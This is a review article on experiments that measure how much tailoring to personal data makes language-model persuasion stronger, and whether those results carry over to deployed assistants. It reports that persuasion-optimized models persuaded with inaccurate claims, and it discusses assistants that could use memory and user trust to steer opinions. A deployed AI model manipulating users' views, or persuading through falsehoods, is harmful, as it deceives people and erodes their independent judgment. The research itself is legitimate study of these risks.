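# Do Laboratory Findings on AI-Personalized Persuasion Carry Over to Deployed Systems?

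## How experiments test personalized persuasion

Personalized persuasion means trying to change someone's mind with a message tailored to what the persuader knows about them. Canvassers and salespeople have long done this, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it automatically for very many people at once. Experiments have measured how much more persuasive tailoring makes a message. They usually find that it adds little to the effect of a good generic message, often less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. But most participants used the model only once, for a few minutes, and it had only a handful of facts about them. It is unclear whether the results apply to an assistant that someone has talked to almost daily for a year.

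Personalization means fitting the content of a message or conversation to the individual recipient. Microtargeting, an older term from politics and advertising, is broader because it also covers choosing who sees which ready-made message. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, a paper on AI in elections, uses the term for campaigns that target individuals by address or phone number and for those that target groups who share a religion or postcode. To show what tailoring is meant to do, Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, imagine a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man whose education ended at high school, who get very different messages about the same issue.

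Experiments compare personalized messages with a generic message, which is written without information about the recipient and meant to persuade anyone. A generic message can be just as well written, so tailoring can beat it only if people differ in which arguments persuade them. If the same argument works best on both a liberal graduate and a religious conservative, a profile of the recipient doesn't help the persuader.

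### The standard experiment

The cleanest example of the usual design comes from Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ended up with answers from 8,587 of them. Everyone first filled in a short questionnaire, which gave the researchers ten facts per person: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. This set of facts is the profile. A computer then assigned each person at random to one of four conditions:

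- a control group (10% of participants), who read nothing and went straight to the final questions;
- a generic group (16%), who read an argument of about 200 words that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had written without seeing any profile;
- a tailored group (64%), whose argument GPT-4 wrote after receiving one, three, five, seven or nine facts from the reader's own profile;
- a wrongly tailored group (10%), whose argument GPT-4 wrote for attributes the reader did not have.

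Afterwards, everyone answered five questions about one of four issues, such as support for NATO or sanctions on China. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute differences between the groups to what people read, because with enough people the groups start out alike on average in party, age, stubbornness and everything else. Chance can also produce a gap, and the researchers use statistics to estimate how large that gap is likely to be.

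The wrongly tailored group, which reads messages written for someone else, tests whether the match between profile and reader matters. Tailored text might differ from generic text in tone or structure just because the model was given a different task. If messages tailored to the wrong person persuaded readers as well as messages tailored to the right one, the match could not explain any advantage over generic text.

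The instructions in the generic and tailored conditions have to be as close as possible to help isolate the effect of tailoring. In both conditions, Hackenburg and Margetts told the model that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose arguments, tone and style for maximum effect and pass for a human. The tailored version added the profile and an instruction not to mention it. Researchers found this kind of control hard to get before language models. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that a human who customizes a message also introduces delay and a social element, so the customized message differs from the generic one in more than its customization. Their own experiments compared a generic message, a microtargeted message and two kinds of six-turn conversation. They also mapped the texts mathematically by meaning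 to check that the core arguments overlapped across conditions while the presentation differed.

Other researchers replace the single message with a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 0–100 scale, explained their view in their own words, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the same statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In the later experiments, about half of the persuasive conversations, chosen at random, used personal information: the participant's starting attitude, their written explanation, and nine further items that included trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them.

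An experiment's final question also affects what it can show. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked people to rate how persuasive they found political ads that did or did not match their personality. Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring attitude change. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the messages people rated as persuasive were rarely the ones that shifted attitudes. Readers can therefore rate a tailored ad as persuasive without changing their opinion.

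### Persuasive effect and personalization gain

Two subtractions turn the answers into results. The persuasive effect compares people who met some form of persuasion with people who did not:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \text{mean}_{\text{treated}} - \text{mean}_{\text{control}}$$

The personalization gain compares two groups that both met persuasion:

$$\text{personalization gain} = \text{mean}_{\text{tailored}} - \text{mean}_{\text{generic}}$$

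The added effect of personalization is the effect of the tailored message minus the effect of the generic one. Both effects are measured against the same control mean, which cancels in the subtraction, so Hackenburg and colleagues leave the control group out of this estimate.

In a hypothetical experiment, the control group ends with an average of 50 on the agreement scale, the generic group 58 and the tailored group 58.5. The tailored message has a persuasive effect of 8.5 points relative to the control group, but the personalization gain is only the 0.5-point difference between the tailored and generic groups.

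Without a generic condition, a study can show that an AI system persuades, but not whether it needs information about its audience to do so. If the researchers had run only the tailored and control conditions, they would have found that a personalized AI message moved opinion by 8.5 points, and most readers would have credited the personalization. A message written without any information about the recipient would have achieved 8 of those points.

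Comparing a tailored model with human persuaders can similarly overstate the gain from tailoring. If the example included another group that heard from a human and ended at 54, the tailored model would beat the human by 4.5 points, but 4 of those points would come from the model being a better persuader in general and only 0.5 from tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate for ten minutes against a human or GPT-4, and the opponent either did or did not receive six facts about them. GPT-4 with the facts clearly outdid humans without them, and the original article concluded that it also outdid GPT-4 without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later found a calculation error and, in *Author Correction*, withdrew the second conclusion because the direct comparison is not statistically significant (P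 = 0.07). The result against humans stands, but it does not measure the gain from tailoring.

"Not significant" does not mean zero, either, and small gains are expensive to detect. If each group has $n$ people and their answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $\sigma$ points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. With an assumed spread of 25 points and 1,000 people per group, the margin is roughly 2.2 points either way, which would swallow the half-point gain of the example whole. Shrinking the margin to half a point would take around 19,000 people per group. Asking for opinions beforehand helps a lot: if the earlier answer correlates at 0.8 with the later one, the researchers can subtract out most of the spread, and about 7,000 per group will do. Argyle and colleagues, with some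 1,800 people in each of two experiments, describe their design as able to detect differences of 2 points or more. A true gain of one point could easily have escaped them.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

Even a precise estimate of how much personalization increases persuasion describes only the kind of encounter the experiment tested. External validity refers to whether a cause-and-effect relationship found in one study holds elsewhere. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* describes the classic worry that results from psychology and economics experiments on college students may not apply to the broader public. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) distinguishes four things that can change between a study and the world: the population, the treatment, the outcome and the context.

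The makeup of the sample is probably the smallest problem in applying laboratory findings on personalized persuasion to deployed systems. Paid survey-takers are not representative of the public (Hackenburg and Margetts's Prolific sample leaned liberal), but researchers can recruit more widely or reweight the responses. Deployed systems can differ from the laboratory in five other ways that reweighting cannot correct.

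The most obvious difference between experiments and deployed systems is the depth of the profile. Laboratory profiles hold a few survey answers, whereas the operator of a deployed system may have months of conversation and records of what a person bought, read or ignored. How much this weakens the experiments' relevance depends on who is doing the persuading. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend the ten personal attributes they used as the sort of data that political campaigns hold and use. This is a good defence when the concern is a campaign with a voter file, but it is much weaker for AI assistants.

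Participants also typically have only one conversation on a given issue, or read one message. A product with memory carries information from past conversations into later ones, so it can return in June to a doubt that the user voiced in March.

Hackenburg and colleagues used feedback on what worked to train a second model. It learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change minds, then picked the most promising of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. But the model learned what tends to persuade people from conversations with many of them. It did not try something on one person, observe the result, and try something else on the same person the following week, as a deployed system in principle could.

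Users' trust in the system may differ too. Participants in an experiment usually haven't used the system before, and they have often read a consent form that mentions AI. Someone whose assistant has been right about tax forms and recipes for a year has reason to believe its next answer. That trust may not make tailored messages more persuasive, though. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier findings that people think less of a message once they realize that someone has targeted them. Long-term users have more chances to notice this.

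The last difference is whether people have to engage with the message. Experimenters pay them to read or converse, which is known as forced exposure. Outside experiments, as Chen and colleagues stress, people must receive a message before they can accept it, and most messages compete with everything else on the screen. The average effect on everyone a persuader tries to reach is the share who receive the message multiplied by the effect on those who do. If one person in ten reads the messages in the invented example, the generic effect falls from 8 points to 0.8, the tailored effect from 8.5 to 0.85, and the gain from tailoring from 0.5 to 0.05. Forced exposure can also hide a benefit of tailoring. If the tailored message interests slightly more people, so that 12% read it instead of 10%, its average effect is 1.02 points and the gain is 0.22, more than four times as large. An experiment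 that pays everyone to read would miss this improvement.

An experiment can underestimate a message's effect in one way and overestimate it in another. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, an experiment on nutrition messages, acknowledges both errors in its survey. A single exposure misses any effect that builds up over a long campaign, while the survey setting forces people to pay more attention to the message than they would in ordinary life. The experiment could not determine which error was larger.

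Researchers have drawn three lessons from the small gains that personalization produces in the laboratory. The first is that the gains will stay small in deployed systems, because the strongest argument for a position depends on the issue and hardly at all on the audience. Hackenburg and Margetts raise this possibility, though they call their own result a likely lower bound. Teeny and Matz, whose letter prompted the reply from Hackenburg and Margetts, argue instead that tailoring to a few demographic facts is too limited a test to show what richer psychological data could do. The third lesson is that laboratories overstate all persuasion, tailored or generic, because they don't have to get people's attention first. Chen and colleagues supply the main argument for this view.

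## What the laboratory studies found

Six projects supply most of the evidence on whether a language model persuades people better when it knows something about them. In four, researchers measured people's views on a political or social issue after the model had argued with them, and the gain from tailoring was either small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the other two, people mostly rated advertisements and political appeals, and tended to prefer those that fitted their personality or values. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

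### Tailoring and political attitudes

Hackenburg and Margetts found that, averaged over the four issues, the generic message raised agreement by 6.20 percentage points over the control group, compared with 4.83 points for the tailored message and 3.12 points for the message tailored to the wrong attributes. The personalization gain was therefore −1.37 points (P = 0.226). If tailoring made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in about 23 of every 100 such experiments. The P-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. A large benefit from this kind of tailoring is implausible, but the data are consistent with either a gain of half a point or a loss of three points.

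The average hides large differences between issues. These are the effects in percentage points, relative to the control group:

| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

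The tailored message beat the generic one only on digital privacy, and the difference was not significant. Messages tailored to the wrong person did just as well there, so the fit between message and reader can't explain the advantage. On China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. The fit did seem to matter on NATO, where a correctly tailored message beat a wrongly tailored one by almost five points, but the generic message beat both. The messages hardly moved opinion on renewable energy, probably because nearly everyone already supported it.

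Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two reasons why information about the reader might make a message worse. GPT-4 may have had a poor grasp of what particular demographic groups believe, and the training that makes models agreeable to human raters may reduce a group's range of opinion to one typical view. A message to a Democrat would then address a stereotype of a Democrat, which could put off the actual reader. Both explanations attribute the result to GPT-4 tailoring messages poorly rather than to tailoring itself. The experiment can't distinguish them from the simpler possibility that the best arguments are the same for everyone.

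*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which method of personalization works best, and by how much, than whether personalization can help, because a personalized approach has strictly more freedom than a generic one. This reasoning holds for an ideal persuader, who could always ignore the profile and send the generic message. But GPT-4 had instructions to use the profile, and on two of the four issues it would have done better without it.

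Tailoring messages to more attributes did not clearly make them more persuasive either. Each additional attribute changed the effect by 0.13 points on average (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one. No single attribute stood out as the one to target. The tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but this could easily be a chance result, because Hackenburg and Margetts also compared people by gender, education, party, political engagement and religion and found no differences.

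Argyle and colleagues found much the same thing on the topics of immigration and politics in the classroom. Their participant profiles added marital status and income to the usual demographic and political facts, and GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial opinion. The messages and conversations generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the microtargeted message was not clearly better than the generic one. Each experiment compared groups of just over 300 people, so it could have missed gains from microtargeting smaller than about 1.5 to 2 points.

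Argyle and colleagues tested tailoring cleanly only in the single messages, because GPT-4 also received the participant's background in the direct-persuasion conversations and there was no matching conversation without it. Their results on conversation are also a reason for some caution in generalizing from a null result, since a technique that makes no difference in one setup can make a real difference in another. They found that six turns of direct argument persuaded people about as well as one generic message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

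Hackenburg and Margetts had themselves suggested that tailoring might pay off more in a conversation than in a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave it that chance, with a sample large enough to detect a small gain. They supplied personal information in three ways:

- They added the participant's starting attitude and written explanation of it to the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained them further, on conversations accompanied by the participants' attitudes, explanations and nine further demographic and political items.
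- They gave all of this information to a reward model, the second model that scores candidate replies for persuasiveness, both when they trained it and when it chose replies.

Pooled across methods and studies, with more weight on the more precise estimates, the personalization gain was 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain was similar for each method and never exceeded one point. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Science*, covers the same 76,977 participants, so it is not a separate confirmation.

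This is the best estimate available, and it is clearly above zero but small. The average persuasive effect across conditions was 9.4 points, and personalization accounted for roughly a twentieth of that. Personalization's effect is also small compared with the largest gains from other changes. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage were 3.50 points apart in persuasive effect.

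However, the models without personal information still read what the participant typed. Someone who objects to a policy because of its cost will probably say so by the second turn, and any competent model will respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having information about the person in advance, beyond what the model learns during the conversation. Adapting to the participant's replies may also account for some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message, but the experiments did not measure that effect separately.

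### Debating GPT-4

The best-known evidence in favour of personalization comes from a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, who assigned 900 people to debates. Each participant rated a proposition from 1 to 5, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and then had to argue for or against it, regardless of their own view. The opponent took the other side. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the opponent's position.

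The headline number is an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent, with a 95% interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not the same as persuading 81% more people. Salvi and colleagues translate it by comparing a GPT-4 opponent that had personal data with a human opponent that had none. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, since

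$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

That comparison changes two things at once, the kind of debater and the personal data. The other groups help to pull them apart:

| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data against human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data against human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with data against human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
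| GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

Only the last row measures the personalization gain. Its estimate of about 1.49 comes from dividing 1.812 by 1.219, the estimates in the first two rows. The interval comes from Salvi and colleagues' correction of September 2026. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with personal data would win about 60% of the untied comparisons against GPT-4 without it, but the results are compatible with anything from 49% to 69%. GPT-4 beat humans significantly only when it had personal data, but this doesn't show that the data made the difference. Two estimates close to the significance threshold can fall on opposite sides of it even when the gap between them is mostly noise, and each GPT-4 group had only 150 debates.

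The baseline is also unusual because, in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, the debates tended to push people away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been arguing. Someone who spends ten minutes defending school uniforms may come to like them more. The 81.2% therefore describes an advantage over human opponents who, on average, were failing to persuade. It is little help in estimating how many points of agreement personal data would add where generic messages already work well.

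Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in stylistic features such as tone, length and analytical language between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data. If the data helped, it probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose. The effect also weakened on topics where people held strong opinions, and GPT-4 with the data was no longer significantly more persuasive than humans on those topics (+64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%).

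*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reports nearly identical numbers (81.7% with personal data and 21.3% without) from 820 people. The results are so close because the preprint covers an earlier stage of the same experiment, and the two papers share almost all of their data. The other 80 participants came from 40 debates between humans in which one side had personal data, which the researchers were still collecting at that stage.

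### Advertisements that match personality

Simchon and colleagues tailored political ads to openness to experience, a trait that separates people who seek out novelty from people who prefer the familiar. In their first two studies, 440 and 804 British participants each rated ten real Facebook ads from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. A separate language model had scored how well each ad's text should appeal to open-minded readers. For each person $i$ and ad $j$, the researchers calculated the mismatch

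$$\text{mismatch}_{ij} = |z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)|$$

where $z$ puts both scores on a common scale measured in standard deviations. A larger number means a worse fit.

Ratings fell by 0.07 for each unit of mismatch in the first study and by 0.08 in the second. The researchers then had language models rewrite ads for people high or low in openness, and repeated the procedure with about 800 people for each model. Ratings fell by 0.03 per unit for ChatGPT's ads (95% interval 0.02 to 0.04) and by 0.01, which was not quite significant, for those of the older GPT-3. The automated ads showed the same pattern as the real ones, but more weakly. A drop of 0.03 is less than 1% of the rating scale's range.

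Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They simulated showing 100,000 people perfectly matched ads instead of ads with a typical mismatch, and calculated that 2,490 more would be persuaded, meaning that they would rate the ad above the midpoint of the scale. The simulation therefore doesn't support a claim about thousands of changed votes.

They also point to evidence from consumer products that tailoring can work with other traits. It comes from seven experiments with a combined sample of 1,788, although the last recruited people who had taken part before. The researchers had GPT-3 or ChatGPT write iPhone and sneaker ads for different personalities, exercise messages for people who focus on gains or on avoiding losses, and climate speeches that appealed to moral values such as fairness and loyalty. In the earlier experiments, people mostly saw several versions together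 and said which were more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the ads for extraverts, and open-minded people the ads for open-minded people, but agreeableness made no difference. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

In a harder test, each person saw only one version of an iPhone ad and one of a climate speech. People still rated the matching version as more effective, but they were not significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

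Only the last experiment, with 297 people, compared tailored ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on whichever of three personality traits was most extreme in that person. The researchers used one trait because, in trial runs, ChatGPT just added the traits together when given a fuller profile. People said how much they would pay for each product but didn't have to buy anything. When the researchers compared only the first ad each person saw for a product, the tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 higher on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The differences for sneakers were 0.17 and about $5, neither significant. When the researchers instead compared each person's answers to both ads, the extra amount people said they would pay for Rome fell to $58.

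### The results side by side

For each project, the table gives the comparison that comes closest to measuring the gain from personalization. The projects use different units, so the numbers in the last column can't be ranked against each other.

| Project | What the model knew | Contact | Comparison | Sample | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | One 200-word message | Generic message; also a wrongly tailored one | 8,587 | −1.37 pp (about −3.6 to +0.8, calculated from the P-value) |
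| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitude and reason for it; nine further items in two of the methods | Conversation, on average 7 turns and 9 minutes | Conversation without this information | 76,977 | +0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, party and ideology | One message | Generic message | 1,862 and 1,819 | No significant difference; gains below about 1.5–2 pp could escape notice |
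| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Ten-minute debate | GPT-4 without the facts | 900, of whom 300 debated GPT-4 | Odds +48.7% (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
| Simchon and colleagues | Whether to write for high or low openness | Ten short ads | Better-matched against worse-matched ads | About 800 for each model | Rating +0.03 per unit of better match (0.02 to 0.04) with ChatGPT |
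| Seven advertising experiments | One personality trait, in the last experiment | One ad per product at first viewing | Generic ad, in the last experiment | 1,788 in total; 297 in the last | Rating +0.31 SD for Rome (0.08 to 0.53); +0.12 SD for sneakers (−0.11 to 0.35) |

### Why the results differ

A lot depends on the comparison message. Simchon and colleagues, and most of the advertising experiments, compared ads that fitted people with ads that fitted them less well or were meant for someone else. That difference has two parts, what a good match adds to a generic message and what a bad match takes away. The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts is useful here because it had all three kinds of message:

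$$\underbrace{4.83 - 3.12}_{\text{right over wrong: } +1.71} = \underbrace{(4.83 - 6.20)}_{\text{right over generic: } -1.37} + \underbrace{(6.20 - 3.12)}_{\text{generic over wrong: } +3.08}$$

Without the generic message, the study would have estimated that matching adds 1.71 points. Compared with the generic message, matching loses 1.37 points in the same data. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the choice of comparison can reverse the sign of the result. A campaign deciding whether to pay for tailoring should care about the comparison with its best generic message, because it would otherwise send that message.

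The outcome a study measures matters at least as much, since a better-rated message doesn't necessarily change more minds, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* also notes. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. The two are related, but ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions (0.41 squared), so an ad could be rated persuasive and still change nothing.

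Hackenburg and Margetts asked readers what sort of person would find the message compelling. Readers of correctly tailored messages were 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to say someone somewhat similar to themselves. So the tailoring was slightly noticeable to the people it was meant for, but it didn't change their opinions more than the generic messages did.

Topic probably matters too. A weekend in Rome may appeal to different people for different reasons, such as the nightlife or the quiet churches, and most people have no settled position on it to defend. There may be fewer reasons to choose from when arguing for sanctions on China. But topic can't explain everything, since people also gave higher ratings to climate speeches that matched their politics, and the tailored sneaker ads did not clearly beat generic ones. No one has properly separated topic from type of outcome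 by measuring both attitude change and ratings for products and for policies, so the evidence does not show how much of the difference is due to topic alone.

Differences in sample size explain some of the apparent disagreement among the political studies. A true gain of 0.43 points would fall within Hackenburg and Margetts's interval and would be too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. The three results are therefore compatible, even though only the largest study found a significant gain. The debate experiment is harder to compare because its results are reported as odds, but they are also consistent with a small gain, since the interval runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than double.

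### Older models and missing tests

Most of these results come from models that are now outdated. Hackenburg and Margetts used the July 2023 version of GPT-4, Salvi and colleagues used a version from June of that year, and the ads came from GPT-3 and early ChatGPT. A stronger model might make better use of a profile. The main test of this comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran conversations from December 2024 to May 2025 with models including GPT-4.5, two versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3. They also studied a different country and far more issues, and the gain was still less than a point. But those models are also more than a year old, and the gain could change as models improve.

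Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) followed up the work on personality with *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which compared targeted and non-targeted political ads in three studies, with and without pop-up warnings. The targeted ads kept an advantage even when people saw a warning. In one of the earlier advertising experiments, telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities also did not significantly weaken their preference for the ad that matched their own. These results suggest that the preference largely persists when people know about the targeting.

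Pooling the studies does not yet show how much personalization adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations, P = 0.53). Because it tested whether models match humans, it left out experiments without a human comparison, including the work of Hackenburg and Margetts. Only one of the 12 pooled effects was classed as personalized, and it comes from the debates by Salvi and colleagues. That effect compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it does not separate the effect of personalization from other differences between GPT-4 and humans.

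## The case that small gains will carry over to deployed systems

The gains from personalization may be small because the best argument for a position hardly depends on who hears it. If so, an assistant that has a year of a user's conversations to draw on should make much the same argument as a chatbot that has no information about them.

Several researchers lean towards this view. The first possible explanation Hackenburg and Margetts list for why tailoring did not make GPT-4 more persuasive is that the most persuasive case rests on "broadly compelling aspects of the issues themselves". In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Hackenburg calls it plausible that text-based microtargeting is "itself not a very effective messaging strategy", though he thinks it equally possible that GPT-4 just did it badly. After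 the much larger conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the persuasive power of current and near-future AI is likely to come more from prompting and post-training (training after a model's initial stage) than from personalization.

None of these researchers claims that personalization can't work. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts deny having concluded this and say that microtargeting may need richer data than many people expected. The argument that gains will also be small in deployed systems therefore goes further than these researchers do.

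### Parallel updating

Some of the best support for this view comes from research on political persuasion by humans. Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that partisans on both sides update their views roughly in parallel when they receive new information, which rarely if ever backfires. The book synthesizes 23 randomized experiments, according to EGAP's profile *Alexander Coppock*. A 2019 draft of the book describes people as "updating their views in the same direction and by about the same amount", however far apart they start.

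One of these experiments used a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a 14.5% flat tax. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave the article to some participants but not others, first in a sample of about 1,000 online workers and then in one of policy professionals such as Washington staffers and journalists. Among professionals who hadn't read it, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. Reading it moved both parties towards the flat tax by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point, and the same was true of the online workers.

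If most arguments work like this, the one that moves Democrats most will usually be the one that moves Republicans most.

But "about the same amount" leaves some room for tailoring. Coppock says the strong version of the hypothesis, in which information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is trivially easy to refute. In his example, a message moves Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 5, a difference he thinks would rarely matter politically. It could matter for personalization, though. If a second message had the opposite pattern and the audience were evenly split, sending each party its better message would gain a point over sending everyone the same one, more than twice the 0.43-point gain in the conversation experiments.

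### Information as the main mechanism

If people respond similarly to information, a profile adds little to persuasion that relies mainly on information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave models one of eight instructions for persuading people. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Two of the other instructions, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the basic one. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing encourages people to talk about their own experiences without judging them. Both depend more on the particular listener than a list of facts does, so their poor results fit the view that attending to the individual matters less than supplying information.

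The researchers also measured information density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims when told to use information and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, such as different models and instructions, rather than between people. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it explained 75%. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

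Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, then tested what happens when an AI can't supply as much information. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, talked to a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

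The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

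The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much.

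Hackenburg and colleagues say they told the AI to lead with information, and they don't mention giving it any personal data about participants. If it had none, it used only general knowledge and what each person typed to beat champion debaters. This suggests that an AI can be very persuasive without a profile of the person it is talking to, although it doesn't measure the gain from personalization, because no group talked to the same AI after it had been given their profiles.

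The AI's advantage over humans appeared on all ten issues and was significant in 46 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined, as we would expect from parallel updating. However, the AI followed the same basic strategy with everyone, so the result can't show whether a different strategy would have worked better for some groups.

### The redundancy argument

A second reason to expect little from a profile is that people state their own objections in conversation. Suppose a model is arguing for a higher state pension age to a 58-year-old roofer. It might guess from his profile that he worries about doing physical work into his late sixties. Once he has said what he thinks, his answer is a better guide than the profile, since another roofer might object for a quite different reason.

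Recent models do seem to use conversations this way. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had language models identify and rate the persuasive strategies in 4,790 conversations about the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants. Two of the ten strategies were asking about the user's situation or priorities and responding directly to the user's earlier claims. Both were associated with larger attitude changes.

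Redundancy could also explain why personalization helped so little in the earlier conversation experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models some information that people tend to repeat once a conversation begins, such as the reasons for their views. If so, the small gain is weaker evidence about information that people wouldn't volunteer, such as what they have bought or which earlier appeals they ignored.

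In both experiments by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed only 68 words in the whole conversation, while the chatbot wrote more than 600. That is enough for the participant to state one objection, perhaps two. A profile of the person could help the model anticipate others and improve its opening message, which it writes before the person has said anything. This help would matter more outside an experiment, where someone may leave after a single exchange.

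Redundancy can't explain the null results for single messages. A reader of a fixed message gives the model no information, so a profile can't be redundant and ought to be most useful there. Yet Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from tailoring such messages, and neither did Argyle and colleagues.

### Is it really the information?

The evidence that information drives persuasion is less consistent for newer models. Chen and colleagues gave the same information instruction to seven models released in 2025, in two experiments with 19,145 participants, and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. In the second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain instruction, but by only 11.0 with the information instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the information instruction, raising the share by 20.3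 points instead of 17.4. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being told to, so the instruction would add less, but that wouldn't explain why it made GPT-5 so much less persuasive.

Their analysis of the conversations also found that a model's use of named sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their views. The strategy with the strongest association was suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. This could easily be reverse causation, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call once the person has started to agree. The comparison of instructions doesn't have this problem because the researchers assigned them at random, so it is the more serious challenge to the information account.

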